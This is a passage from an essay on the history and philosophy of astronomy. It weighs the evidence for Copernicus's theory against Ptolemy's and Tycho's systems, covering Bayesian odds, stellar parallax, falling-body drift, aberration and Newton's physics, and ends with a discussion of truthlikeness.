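In their example, *u* is 2/11 and *s* is 1/10, which gives 0.69. The unified theory that scientists found has a probability of 0.66, allowing for the chance that a second one exists. If a unified theory had been certain to exist anyway, the figure would be only 0.18. Castellani and colleagues add that this is why a conspiracy theory gets no credit for connecting many events, since it is no surprise that someone could invent one.

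This adds little to Copernicus's case. Once astronomers knew that all five planets kept in step with the Sun, the geometry guaranteed that a Sun-centred arrangement would fit. The five matches are the surprising part, and they are already included in the phase calculation. Tycho's arrangement has the same link, so even if the fit were surprising, it would not favour Copernicus over Tycho.

### The full systems and the cores

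Copernicus's full system is no simpler than Ptolemy's by a count of either circles or adjustable parameters. Each planet has the same five parameters in both systems. The Sun's motion in Ptolemy's system and the Earth's in Copernicus's each need only four, because they have no relative size of circles to fit. This parameter count leaves out the Moon, the latitudes and some finer corrections, such as the extra devices for Mercury.

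| Theory | Sun or Earth | Each planet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| Ptolemy with the link | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| Ptolemy without the link | 4 | 7 | 39 |

The full systems have 29 parameters each, so Akaike's criterion penalizes them equally and only their fit can separate them. Even the ten extra parameters would hardly matter compared with the errors in the tables. In December 1591 the Ptolemaic prediction for Saturn was wrong by about 2.8°. If Tycho's observations were accurate to 4 arcminutes, that one night counts some 880 points against the Ptolemaic tables and about 3 at most against the Copernican tables. But the Ptolemaic error comes from outdated parameters for Saturn, not from the assumption that the Earth is at rest.

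Myrvold also considers the systems with every value filled in. He treats both as implying the observations, so each has a likelihood of 1, and no observation makes another more probable. The difference between the cores then appears in the priors, because a full system cannot be more probable than its core combined with those values. He concludes that Copernicus's full system is much more probable than Ptolemy's unless the Copernican core was much less probable to begin with.

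Both systems were sometimes wrong by several degrees, so neither implied the planets' exact positions. Myrvold's argument works better for broad facts that both systems got right, such as when the planets move backward. The full systems gave equally strong reason to expect those facts, but Copernicus's core gave stronger reason than Ptolemy's because of the shared yearly motion.

### Where the numbers come from

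The figure of 60 million depends on invented priors. The physicist Louis Lyons, whom Trotta quotes, joked that Bayesians answer the question everyone cares about "by using assumptions no-one believes". In this case, nobody knows how probable a given phase was before astronomers looked, or whether the five phases were independent. Myrvold notes that there is no historical record of any astronomer holding Ptolemy's theory without the link.

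The table below therefore repeats the calculation with other assumptions. Its last column is for an astronomer who, for reasons of physics, starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a moving Earth.

| What one might expect if the Earth is at rest | Chance of the five matches | Resulting odds on a moving Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent phases, 5° margin | 1 in 60 million | 60,000 to 1 for |
| Independent phases, 10° margin | 1 in 1.9 million | 1,900 to 1 for |
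| A 1 in 10 chance that all five share a phase, which could be any | 1 in 360 | 3 to 1 against |
| A 1 in 10 chance that all five follow the Sun | 1 in 10 | 100 to 1 against |

Independence matters far more than the margin. An astronomer could reasonably choose the last row if he thought that the Sun, as the brightest body in the sky, might well govern the planets' motions. The matches would then make him ten times less confident that the Earth is at rest, but he would still believe it.

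The matches favour Copernicus's core in every row, though how strongly is uncertain. They would stop favouring it only for someone certain that a resting Earth required the link, and Myrvold points out that this would mean giving zero probability to a Ptolemaic system without the link. Whether the matches make a moving Earth the more probable view depends on how strong the evidence against it was.

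## Judging the evidence against the new theory

Some of the evidence against a moving Earth was good. If the Earth moved around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift over the year, but no shift was visible. A stone dropped from a tower lands at the tower's foot, although on a moving Earth the ground should have moved on while the stone fell. Copernicans could answer both objections, but nobody confirmed their answers by measurement until the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Without those measurements, someone judging the theory in 1600 had to work out what each objection assumed.

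### The missing shift of the stars

A nearby tree seems to shift against distant hills as one walks past it. Stellar parallax, the yearly shift that a moving Earth should cause, works in the same way and is smaller for more distant stars. In six months the Earth crosses from one side of its orbit to the other, a distance of 2 if the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1. For small angles in radians,

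distance of the star = 2 ÷ yearly shift.

Tycho Brahe looked for this shift in the stars' positions repeatedly and found nothing, as Blair (1990) recounts in *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System*. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, takes one arcminute, or 0.000291 radian, as the smallest shift Tycho could have detected. If the Earth moves, the stars must then be at least 2/0.000291, or about 6,875, times as far away as the Sun. Saturn, the most distant planet then known, is 9.5 times as far away as the Sun, so the stars would be more than 700 times as far away as Saturn. Tycho's own figures give about the same ratio of star distance to Sun distance, since he put the Sun at 1,142 Earth radii and the stars, if Copernicus was right, at about 7,850,000.

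If the Earth is at rest, the stars should show no annual shift, whatever their distance. Tycho could therefore put them just beyond Saturn, at about 14,000 Earth radii. Copernicus accepted an enormous gap between Saturn and the stars, and wrote in *De revolutionibus* that the absence of a shift "proves their immense height".

### The size of the stars

The stars' great distance caused a further problem. To the naked eye, bright stars look like small discs. Tycho measured the brightest class as about 2 arcminutes wide and the third class as about 1 arcminute. An object's real width is its apparent width in radians multiplied by its distance, so a star 1 arcminute wide at a distance of 6,875 would be 0.000291 × 6,875 = 2 units across. That is as wide as the Earth's orbit and more than 200 times as wide as the Sun. The brightest stars would be twice that width.

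One can reach this result without knowing the distance. A star's apparent width and its yearly shift both shrink in proportion as the star gets farther away, so

star's width ÷ width of the Earth's orbit = star's apparent width ÷ its yearly shift.

Any star with a visible disc and no detectable shift therefore had to be larger than the Earth's orbit. According to *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), two later critics of Copernicus, Locher and Scheiner, argued that this was true of every star.

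If the Earth was at rest, the same measurements gave ordinary star sizes. A bright star just beyond Saturn would be about 80% as wide as the Sun. But Graney notes that Tycho had not measured this distance. Tycho could choose one that gave reasonable sizes, while a Copernican had to place the stars much farther away because no one had detected the expected shift in their positions.

Christoph Rothmann, the court astronomer at Kassel and a Copernican, asked Tycho what was absurd about a star as large as the Earth's orbit, since no star could be too large for an infinite Creator. Tycho answered that God loves order and proportion. Kepler replied by comparing speeds instead of sizes, as *Of Mites and Men* (2018) describes. If the Earth is at rest, stars 14,000 Earth radii away must circle it every day, at about 6,500 km per second. Neither side could show by measurement that the enormous sizes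 or speeds in the other's theory were impossible.

### What the telescope changed

Galileo thought the telescope had removed the problem. In his *Dialogue* of 1632, he gave the brightest stars an apparent width of at most 5 arcseconds (60 arcseconds make an arcminute) and the faintest visible ones 5/6 of an arcsecond. The Sun looks 2,160 times as wide as one of these faint stars. If such a star is as large as the Sun, it must be 2,160 times as far away, and Galileo claimed that its yearly shift would then be too small to detect.

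The calculation does not support Galileo. At that distance the shift would be 2/2,160 radian, or about 3 arcminutes, which Tycho could have detected without a telescope. If the brightest stars were also as large as the Sun, they would be only 360 times as far away as the Sun and would shift by 19 arcminutes. *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010) reports that Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer in Bologna, harshly criticised Galileo for claiming to have solved the problem.

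Riccioli measured the discs of 21 stars by comparing them with careful drawings of Jupiter, and described the method so that others could repeat it. He found that Sirius, the brightest star, was 18 arcseconds wide. The telescope had made the stars look smaller, but it also let astronomers rule out smaller shifts in their positions, so the actual sizes implied by Copernicus's theory were no smaller than before. In Riccioli's tables of 1651, the stars are at most 18 times as wide as the Earth if the Earth rests, and thousands or tens of thousands of times as wide if it moves.

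The discs Riccioli measured were not the bodies of the stars. *On the telescopic disks of stars* (Graney and Grayson, 2010) traces how astronomers found this out. Christiaan Huygens argued in 1659 that stars were points, because they looked smaller when he put smoked glass in the telescope. The astronomer John Flamsteed was not convinced, because he thought the soot simply blocked most of the light.

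A better test came from the Moon. In 1720 Edmond Halley pointed out that the bright stars Aldebaran and Spica vanish instantly when the Moon passes in front of them. The Moon moves against the stars by about half an arcsecond every second, so a disc 4 arcseconds wide would take some 7 seconds to disappear. Halley concluded that the discs were an "Optick Fallacy". Jeremiah Horrocks had seen stars in the Pleiades cluster vanish just as suddenly, but his observations appeared in print only after Riccioli's book.

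George Airy explained the discs in 1835. Light is a wave and spreads slightly as it passes through a telescope's round opening, so even a perfect point of light produces a small disc surrounded by faint rings. A narrower opening produces a wider disc. A bright star looks wider than a faint one because more of the disc's dim edge is visible. Riccioli covered most of his lens, leaving a hole that Graney thinks was about half an inch across. By Airy's figures, a bright star seen through such a hole would have a disc about 16 arcseconds wide, close to Riccioli's 18 for Sirius.

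### The stone and the tower

The Earth's daily rotation raised a different objection. At 45° latitude, the ground would move east at about 330 metres a second. A stone dropped from a 100-metre tower takes 4.5 seconds to fall, and in that time the tower would move about 1.5 km. If the stone simply fell towards the Earth's centre, it would land 1.5 km west of the tower. It actually lands at the foot of the tower, which Aristotle's followers took as proof that the Earth is at rest.

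Galileo answered in two steps, which MacTutor's *Galileo's Dialogue* gives in translation. He first asked what people actually see. They see the stone stay close to the tower all the way down. They conclude that it falls in a straight line only because they assume that the tower is at rest. If the tower moves, a stone that stays beside it must be moving sideways too. The observation therefore can't prove that the Earth rests, because the argument has already assumed it. (The philosopher Paul Feyerabend later made much of this exchange.)

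Galileo then had to explain why the stone would keep up with the tower. He described a closed cabin on a ship, with flies, fish in a bowl and a bottle dripping into a jar. Whether the ship is at anchor or sailing steadily, the flies and fish move as easily in one direction as in another and the drops fall into the jar, because everything in the cabin shares the ship's motion. A stone on a tower shares the Earth's motion in the same way.

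This answer removed the expected 1.5 km displacement, but Galileo went too far when he concluded that no such experiment could reveal the Earth's motion. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) explains that a rotating Earth differs from a ship sailing steadily in a straight line. The top of a tower is farther from the Earth's axis than the foot, so it moves east slightly faster. A stone dropped from the top keeps this extra speed and should land a little to the east.

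Riccioli saw this, and counted the absence of any known drift as evidence against the Earth's rotation. He also argued that a cannonball fired north should curve east, and that skilled gunners would have noticed. But he did not work out how large the effects should be. At 45° latitude, a ball that covers 1 km at 300 metres a second drifts sideways by only about 17 cm. Gunners of the time were unlikely to notice that, so the lack of reports was very weak evidence.

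### Measuring the drift

For a fall from height *h* at latitude λ, the drift to the east is

*d* = ⅔ (2π/*T*) cos λ √(2*h*³/*g*),

where *T* is the time the Earth takes to rotate and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. *Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Seventy-Seven Arguments Against the Motion of the Earth* (2010) gives this formula. A fall of 100 metres at 45° latitude produces a drift of about 1.5 cm, which a breeze or an unsteady release can easily hide.

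Isaac Newton suggested the experiment to Robert Hooke in 1679, with a fall of 20 or 30 yards. Hooke tried it without success. The expected drift for a 25-metre fall in London is less than 2 mm.

Giambattista Guglielmini made the first serious measurement in Bologna in 1791. According to Giannini's *Gianantonio Tadini and falling bodies*, Guglielmini dropped 16 lead balls 78 metres down the inside of the city's Asinelli tower. He waited until each ball hung perfectly still before releasing it, and recorded where it struck a wax plate. On average the balls landed 8.4 lines to the east and 5.3 lines to the south (a line is a twelfth of an inch), compared with his predictions of 7.6 and 6.2.

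The agreement was misleading, because both predictions were wrong. Guglielmini had assumed that gravity pulls in the same direction throughout the fall. It always pulls towards the Earth's centre, so as the ball travels east, gravity pulls it slightly back. Gianantonio Tadini, who repeated the experiment in Bergamo, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace both found that the eastward drift should be a third smaller and that there should be no southward drift. Guglielmini had also waited six months before using a plumb line to find the point directly below the release, which may explain much of the error in his measurements.

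Later experimenters did better.

| Experimenter | Height of fall | Measured drift east | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guglielmini, 1791 | 78 m | 18.9 mm | 10.7 mm |
| Benzenberg, 1802 | 76 m | 9.0 mm | 8.6 mm |
| Reich, 1831 | 158 m | 28.4 mm | 29.0 mm |

The figures come from *How can one detect the rotation of the Earth "around the Moon"?* (2011). According to the paper, Reich's stated error of 0.4 mm is probably ten times too small. Even an error of 4 mm would leave a clear eastward drift.

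### Bradley's unexpected motion

Hooke had also tried to settle whether the Earth moves around the Sun. In 1669 he claimed to have found a parallax for the star Gamma Draconis, but *Parallax and Aberration* (2015) notes that he reported only four measurements. Samuel Molyneux and James Bradley, the professor of astronomy at Oxford, began observing the same star in 1725 to check his result.

The star did move with a period of one year, as parallax required, but the timing was three months off. *A Letter from the Reverend Mr. James Bradley* reports that it drifted south from December to March, turned back, and by September was 39 arcseconds north of its March position.

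Bradley eventually realised that the cause was the speed of light. If someone carries an upright tube through rain that falls straight down, a drop that enters at the top will hit the side unless they tilt the tube forward. A telescope on a moving Earth must tilt in the same way to catch light from a star, so the star appears slightly displaced in the direction of the Earth's motion, an effect astronomers call aberration. That direction turns through a full circle in a year.

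The angle of tilt gives the ratio of the Earth's speed to that of light. Using all his stars, Bradley estimated the greatest displacement at about 20¼ arcseconds either way, so light must travel about 10,200 times as fast as the Earth. The Earth takes a year to cover its orbit, which is 2π times its distance from the Sun. Light should therefore take 365.25 days ÷ (2π × 10,200), or about 8 minutes and 13 seconds, to reach the Earth from the Sun. Astronomers who timed the eclipses of Jupiter's moons had found values between 7 and 11 minutes, so a different kind of observation supported Bradley's explanation.

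Bradley found that bright and faint stars shifted by the same amount once he allowed for their positions in the sky. Parallax would vary with a star's distance, but aberration depends only on the observer's speed. Anyone who still believed the Earth was at rest would have had to give every star its own yearly motion, all with the same period and matching sizes, much as Ptolemy had given every planet a circle that followed the Sun.

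The letter was read to the Royal Society in January 1729, according to MacTutor. It was strong evidence that the Earth moves, but it did not answer the original objection. Bradley found no parallax, and he thought he would have noticed one of even one arcsecond, so Gamma Draconis had to be more than 400,000 times as far away as the Sun. He admitted that opponents of Copernicus "have still room on that Account, to object".

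### Bessel's parallax

Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel finally measured a convincing parallax at Königsberg in 1838. He chose the double star 61 Cygni because it moves unusually fast across the sky, which suggested that it was close. His telescope had a lens cut in half. He could slide one half along the other to bring the images of two stars together, and a fine screw showed how far he had moved it. He used this to find the angle between 61 Cygni and each of two fainter stars nearby, measuring each angle about 100 times over a year.

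Astronomers now define parallax as half the full yearly shift. Bessel's value was 0.314 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.020, which puts 61 Cygni about 657,000 times as far away as the Sun. Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, reanalysed his data and got almost the same result. The modern value is 0.286 arcseconds. Bessel got different values from his two comparison stars, 0.369 and 0.260, and Reid and Menten suspect that temperature changes affected his instrument more than he had allowed for.

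Wilhelm Struve had announced a parallax of 0.125 arcseconds for the star Vega a year earlier. This was very close to the true value of 0.130, but only by luck. With more data he raised his figure to 0.261.

The full yearly shift of 61 Cygni, which Bessel measured, is about 0.57 arcseconds. That is roughly a hundredth of the arcminute that Tycho could have detected, so he could not have seen it however carefully he observed. Instruments closed this gap slowly, with the accuracy of star positions improving by a factor of about 5.5 per century after Tycho (Høg 2017, *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years*).

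### Two questions to ask about an objection

When an observation seems to refute a new theory, the first question is whether it contradicts the theory's core or only the core combined with some assumption about instruments, distances or physics. If the theory's defenders give up such an assumption, the second question is whether doing so commits them to a claim that others can check.

| Objection to a moving Earth | Assumption behind it | What a defender could predict instead | Evidence for the prediction |
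|---|---|---|---|
| The stars show no yearly shift | They are not far beyond Saturn | A much smaller yearly shift | Bessel, 1838 |
| The stars would be gigantic | They are as wide as they look | They vanish at once behind the Moon | Halley, 1720 |
| Stones land at the foot of the tower | A falling stone loses the tower's motion | A small drift to the east | Benzenberg, 1802 |

None of the three objections by itself contradicts the core of Copernicus's theory, but not all defences of that core can be tested. Rothmann's appeal to God's power would have fitted stars of any size, so no observation could have counted for or against it. The claim that the stars' discs were an illusion was a much better defence, because astronomers could test it with the Moon.

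It can be hard to tell whether an observation tests the core of a theory. Blair describes how Tycho once thought he had a direct test. In Ptolemy's arrangement Mars is always farther away than the Sun, but in Copernicus's it comes much closer than the Sun at opposition. The closer Mars is, the more it seems to shift when observed from different points on the Earth, or from one place as the sky turns overnight. In 1584 Tycho wrote that Mars shifted less than the Sun, which would have refuted Copernicus. In 1588 he wrote that the same observations showed Mars shifting more. By then he had devised his own system, in which Mars also comes closer than the Sun.

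Tycho did not measure the Sun's shift for this test but used the ancient value of nearly 3 arcminutes. The true value is under 9 arcseconds. Mars shifts by only about 17 arcseconds at an average opposition, which was too little for him to measure reliably. The test would have been decisive in principle, but it relied on a distance to the Sun that was too small by a factor of about 20.

### Distance as an escape and as a claim

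Copernicus had little reason to say that the stars were very far away except that the shift was missing. He mentioned the brilliance of their light, but that gave no distance. A failed search could not refute him either, because his followers could always say the stars were farther away, which a critic could fairly call an evasion. After Tycho failed to find the shift, the stars had to be at least 6,875 times as far away as the Sun, and after Bradley also failed, more than 400,000 times.

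But the theory left only the size of the shift open. If the Earth moves, each star must trace a small ellipse once a year. The shape of the ellipse depends on where the star is in the sky, and the star's place on it on any date depends on where the Earth is. Bradley found a yearly motion of 39 arcseconds, far larger than the parallax he was looking for, but he did not count it as parallax because its timing was wrong. A claim that rules out so much has content, even if nobody can say when instruments will be good enough to confirm it.

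Bayes' theorem can be used to work out how much the missing shift should have counted. If the Earth is at rest, the probability of seeing no shift is 1. If it moves, the probability equals the chance that the stars are more than 6,875 times as far away as the Sun. An astronomer who put this chance at 1 in 100 should have made the odds 100 times worse for Copernicus. That factor of 100 is much smaller than the factor of 60 million in his favour from the planets' link with the Sun, but larger than the factor of 10 that the link gives on the assumptions least favourable to him.

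Each failed search should also have lowered the odds less than a simple count of failures suggests. An astronomer who already believed the stars were at least 6,875 times as far away as the Sun had no particular reason to expect them just beyond that limit.

### How reasonable the critics were

Riccioli listed 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against it, but Graney shows that he didn't decide the matter by counting them, as later writers mockingly claimed. Riccioli thought there were good replies to all 49 and to most of the 77, and he dismissed some arguments on his own side as foolish. He was persuaded by a few objections that he thought nobody could answer, above all the sizes of the stars and the lack of the expected drift in falling bodies. Graney concludes that, given what astronomers knew in 1651, Riccioli's preference for a resting Earth had real scientific strength.

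Not all historians agree. J. L. Heilbron, whom Graney cites, held that Riccioli's opposition ultimately rested on faith. Religion mattered to Tycho, who told a correspondent that scripture was an obstacle to accepting the Earth's motion. According to Blair, he had also rejected that motion on physical grounds by 1574, years before he began to check Copernicus's numbers closely.

These motives do not weaken the star-size argument. Tycho and Riccioli measured what they could see, and their geometry was correct, but they mistook the discs they saw for the stars' real bodies, as Galileo did. Their assumption that the universe must have pleasing proportions was weaker. Hooke objected in 1674 that nobody had shown the world to have the harmony people imagined, though his objection applied equally to Copernicans who admired the harmony of their own system.

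By 1730 it was much harder to argue on these grounds that the Earth was at rest. Halley had given good reason to think the stars' discs were an illusion, and Bradley had found an effect of the Earth's motion in every star he examined. Astronomers had still not detected parallax, but Bradley did not expect most of them to reject the Earth's motion for that reason.

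## Checking a third theory, and what "more correct" means

A third theory might share Copernicus's advantages over Ptolemy, so those advantages alone do not show that his theory is correct. Tycho Brahe published a third theory in 1588. In this Tychonic system, the Earth stays still, the Moon and the Sun circle the Earth, and the five planets circle the Sun. Timberlake describes it as essentially Copernicus's theory with a stationary Earth.

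### The same motions with the Earth at rest

We can turn Copernicus's system into Tycho's by shifting the whole picture at each moment so that the Earth always stays at the same point. All the bodies shift together, so the distances between them do not change. Paillusson and Booth (2020), in *Physics and science*, illustrate this with computer drawings of the Sun, the Earth and Mars. The paths look completely different in the two systems, but the bodies' positions relative to one another are the same at each moment.

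In Tycho's system, the Sun carries the whole orbit of Mars around the Earth. If the orbits are plain circles, Mars has the same distance from the Earth at opposition, and the same daily backward motion, as in Copernicus's theory.

No measurement of the directions or distances between the Earth, the Sun and the planets could therefore distinguish Tycho's system from Copernicus's. Tycho's system also avoided the objections to a moving Earth. It predicted no yearly shift in the stars, allowed them to be of ordinary size, and needed no new physics to explain why a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot.

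### Dividing the credit

Copernicus claimed both that the planets circle the Sun and that the Earth moves. Tycho accepted only the claim about the planets, and that claim accounts for nearly everything that had favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy. The planets' apparent motions are linked to the Sun's because the planets circle it. The timing and length of their backward movements follow from the sizes and periods of the orbits, whether the Earth or the Sun is at rest.

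Leaving out Tycho's theory can badly distort the result. Suppose an astronomer starts equally confident in all three theories. As in the earlier calculations, the planets' link with the Sun had a 1 in 60 million chance under Ptolemy's core, and the stars had a 1 in 100 chance of being far enough away to hide their yearly shift.

| Theory | Chance of the link with the Sun | Chance of seeing no yearly shift | Probability given both |
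|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 1 in 60 million | 1 | About 1 in 60 million |
| Copernicus | 1 | 1 in 100 | About 1% |
| Tycho | 1 | 1 | About 99% |

If Ptolemy had been the only rival, Copernicus would have been ahead by 600,000 to 1. These figures are invented, but the link with the Sun gives Copernicus no advantage over Tycho whatever figures we choose.

One fact about the planets did favour a moving Earth. In Copernicus's theory the Earth is a planet, and it fits into the series because its period and its distance from the Sun both lie between those of Venus and Mars. In Tycho's system the year is the time the Sun takes to circle the Earth, so there was no reason for the year to fit into a series of orbits round the Sun. The earlier explanation of why Venus stays near the Sun relied on this fit. Venus's period is shorter than a year, and the explanation inferred from this that its orbit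 is smaller than the Earth's. Tycho would have needed an extra rule to make that inference.

If the year was equally likely to take any of the six places in the order of periods under Tycho's theory, the chance that it would fit was 1 in 6. Counting this fit as evidence would reduce his theory's lead over Copernicus's from 100:1 to about 17:1.

The fit became much more striking in 1619, when Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If periods are measured in years and distances in multiples of the Earth's, the square and the cube are both 1 for the Earth. Mars has a period of 1.881 and a distance of 1.524, and 1.881² and 1.524³ are both about 3.54.

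Isaac Newton noted in Book III of his *Principia* (1687) that the orbital periods and the sizes of the orbits are the same whether the Earth or the Sun moves. But in Tycho's system, Kepler's rule relating periods to distances would have to cover five orbits round the Sun and one round the Earth. The Moon, which does circle the Earth, does not fit the same pattern. If Kepler's rule is applied to the Moon's orbit, a body circling the Earth at the Sun's distance should take about 570 years, not one.

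| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The planets' link with the Sun, and the timing and length of their backward movements | The planets circle the Sun |
| The phases of Venus | Venus circles the Sun |
| The place of the year in the series of periods and distances | The Earth circles the Sun |
| Aberration and stellar parallax | The Earth circles the Sun |
| The eastward drift of falling bodies | The Earth turns |

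Crediting the whole of Copernicus's theory with what one part explains would be a mistake. The philosopher Gardner points out that one can take some hypotheses in a theory literally and treat others as convenient devices. Newton also kept two of Copernicus's claims separate, first listing the evidence that the five planets circle the Sun and only later arguing that the Earth does too.

### Was Tycho's theory the best available?

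Many historians and philosophers think the early Copernicans were right by luck, because they lacked good enough reasons for what they believed. Crupi, who disputes this in his chapter for Frigg and colleagues, quotes several of them. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 that Tycho's system was "clearly the best available theory" until Newton's dynamics. Graney wrote that in the middle of the seventeenth century "science backed geocentrism", the view that the Earth is at the centre. He had already reached a similar verdict in *Further Argument Against the Motion of the Earth, Based on Telescopic Observations* (2010), based on Riccioli's argument from the sizes of the stars.

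Crupi replies that Tycho's system is only a variant of Ptolemy's. It fits the broad core that Crupi assigned to Ptolemy's system, and he says one can get it from that system by moving the Sun to the centre of the epicycles of Mercury and Venus without changing the planets' paths. If the two systems share a core, the facts that favour Copernicus over Ptolemy also favour him over Tycho.

That reply depends on leaving the distinctive claim of Tycho's theory, that the planets circle the Sun, out of its core. If the core includes that claim, Tycho's theory gets nearly all the support that Copernicus's does. Moving the Sun also isn't enough to turn Ptolemy's own system into Tycho's. Mars is always farther away than the Sun in Ptolemy's system, but in Tycho's it comes to about half the Sun's distance, so Mars's circles have to shrink too. Turning Copernicus's system into Tycho's requires no change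 of sizes. If small changes make two theories variants of each other, Tycho's is at least as much a variant of Copernicus's as of Ptolemy's.

Crupi also cites a 1614 letter in which Galileo wrote that Tycho's system kept the great difficulties that had led people to abandon Ptolemy's. Galileo does not name them in the quoted passage. They may have included physical problems, such as the whole sky turning once a day. Such problems would not show that Tycho's theory explained the planets any worse.

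Salmon's verdict works best for the three decades after 1588, when Tycho's theory explained almost as much about the planets as Copernicus's and faced fewer objections. His "clearly" is too strong for the years after 1619, because Kepler's rule gave astronomers a good reason to count the Earth as a planet long before Newton explained the rule. *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction* (2025) argues that the lasting weakness of Earth-centred astronomy, which included Tycho's theory, was that nobody could find a reasonable physics for its motions. However, Copernicans had no complete physics either until Newton.

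Graney's phrase also needs qualifying, because the theory that science backed was not Ptolemy's. The frontispiece of Riccioli's 1651 book, reproduced in *Teaching Galileo?* (2011), shows a pair of scales weighing Copernicus's system against one like Tycho's, in which the Earth is at rest. The scales tip towards the system like Tycho's, while Ptolemy's lies discarded on the ground. A 1742 atlas has a similar picture that favours Copernicus, but the atlas still devotes many pages to systems like Tycho's.

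So the early Copernicans were partly justified and partly lucky. They had good reasons to believe that the planets circle the Sun, but much weaker ones to believe that the Earth does.

### Is the choice of centre only a viewpoint?

If Tycho and Copernicus agree on every distance, perhaps they didn't disagree about anything real. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that we can treat any body in a system as the one at rest. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* describes, neither Copernicus's theory nor Ptolemy's can be the true one, though one may be simpler.

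The objection covers only part of the disagreement between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Changing the viewpoint does not change the distances between bodies, and the two theories gave different distances. In Copernicus's simplified system, Venus is always 0.72 units from the Sun. With the distances in Ptolemy's *Planetary Hypotheses*, that separation varies from roughly 80 to 1,000 Earth radii. Whether Venus circles the Sun is therefore a question of fact, whichever body one takes to be at rest.

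The objection is much stronger when we compare Tycho with Copernicus, and more accurate measurements of position would not answer it. Newton answered it by asking what forces cause the motions.

### Newton's answer

According to Newton's laws, a body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it, and when one body pulls another, the other pulls back equally hard. In a group of bodies that affect only one another, these pulls cancel out overall. The group's centre of gravity, the average position of its matter, therefore never speeds up, slows down or turns. Newton asked where the solar system's centre of gravity is and which body stays closest to it.

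Newton estimated that the Sun has 1,067 times as much matter as Jupiter. Jupiter is 5.2 units from the Sun, so their common centre of gravity is 5.2/1,068 = 0.0049 units from the Sun's centre. The Sun's radius is 0.0047 units, so this point is just outside its surface. Even with all the planets on the same side, he found, the centre of gravity would be scarcely one solar diameter from the Sun's centre. The Earth is always more than 100 solar diameters from the Sun's centre.

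Newton's *Principia* did not fully support either side. Newton assumed that the centre of the system does not move, which he said everyone accepted, though some put the Earth there and others the Sun. He concluded that no body permanently occupies the centre. Schliesser notes in *Newton's Principia* that Newton showed that the Sun moves too, though never far from the centre.

One can still describe everything from a resting Earth, but the description then needs an acceleration that no body produces. The Sun's gravity accelerates the Earth by about 6 millimetres per second every second. To treat the Earth as still, one must add an equal and opposite acceleration to every other body in the universe, whatever its distance, in a direction that turns once a year. The Earth's own gravity could supply only about 1/333,000 of the acceleration needed to keep the Sun circling it once a year. If one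 describes the motions from the centre of gravity instead, the pull of one body on another accounts for each acceleration, and this pull weakens with the square of the distance.

Newton had independent evidence for this force. He calculated that if the Moon stopped in its orbit, it would fall about 4.9 metres towards the Earth in the first minute, which is as far as a stone near the ground falls in one second. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone, so the force on it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker. But a fall that lasts 60 times as long covers 3,600 times the distance, so the two effects cancel. The same force therefore explained both falling stones and the Moon before Newton used it to decide whether the Earth moves. As DiSalle puts it, the laws of motion could settle the choice between the two systems without anyone having to pick the most plausible hypothesis.

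The solar system's centre of gravity also accelerates, because the whole system is falling round the centre of the Galaxy. This hardly matters, because all the bodies in the system fall together. The Earth and the Moon also fall together round the Sun, so Newton could treat the Moon's orbit almost as if the Earth were at rest. He put the Sun's disturbance of that orbit at less than 1% of the Earth's pull on the Moon. But the planets' orbits can't be treated this way, because the planets don't fall together with the Earth. The Sun gives Saturn, for example, only about 1/90 of the acceleration it gives the Earth.

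Newton's laws show that the Earth's path bends round a point close to the Sun. They do not show that anything is absolutely at rest, since the whole solar system would behave the same way if it were moving steadily through space. According to Timberlake, astronomers accepted Copernicus's system in the eighteenth century because it agreed with Newton's physics, although they had still not found stellar parallax.

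### How can one false theory be truer than another?

Copernicus's theory as a whole was false. The planets do not move by a few uniform circular motions, the stars do not lie on a single sphere, and the Sun is not at rest. If "more correct" meant "completely true", his theory would have been no more correct than Ptolemy's.

We still often rank false statements by how close they are to the truth. The solar system has eight planets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that "nine" is closer to the truth than "nine billion". Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness. It differs from probability, because "there are some planets" is almost certain to be true but tells us little, while Copernicus's full system was certainly false but got a good deal right.

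Karl Popper proposed the first definition of closeness to the truth in the 1960s. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no additional false ones, or fewer false consequences and no loss of true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

Copernicus's theory implies the truth that the Earth circles the Sun, and Ptolemy's does not. Both imply the falsehood that uniform circular motions carry the planets. Copernicus's theory therefore implies the combined statement "the Earth circles the Sun and uniform circular motions carry the planets", which is false and which Ptolemy's theory does not imply. Because of this extra falsehood, Popper's definition cannot rank Copernicus's theory above Ptolemy's. The same argument applies to any truth one adds to a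 false theory.

Removing a falsehood does not help either, because a theory that still implies another falsehood also loses a true consequence. Suppose two theories both imply a falsehood *f*, and only the worse one implies another falsehood, *g*. The statement "*f* is false or *g* is true" is true because *f* is false. The worse theory implies this statement because it implies *g*. The better theory does not imply it, because it implies *f*, and *f* and the statement together imply *g*.

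Later philosophers tried to avoid such artificial combinations. Some count only a theory's relevant consequences. Others, following Tichý and Risto Hilpinen, measure how closely the world a theory describes resembles the real one. In the standard example, the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, "cold, dry and windy" two, and "cold, dry and still" three.

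The same count is possible for the theories of the planets.

| Claim | Correct answer | Copernicus | Tycho | Ptolemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planets circle the Sun | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Moon circles the Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Earth turns daily | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Earth circles the Sun yearly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
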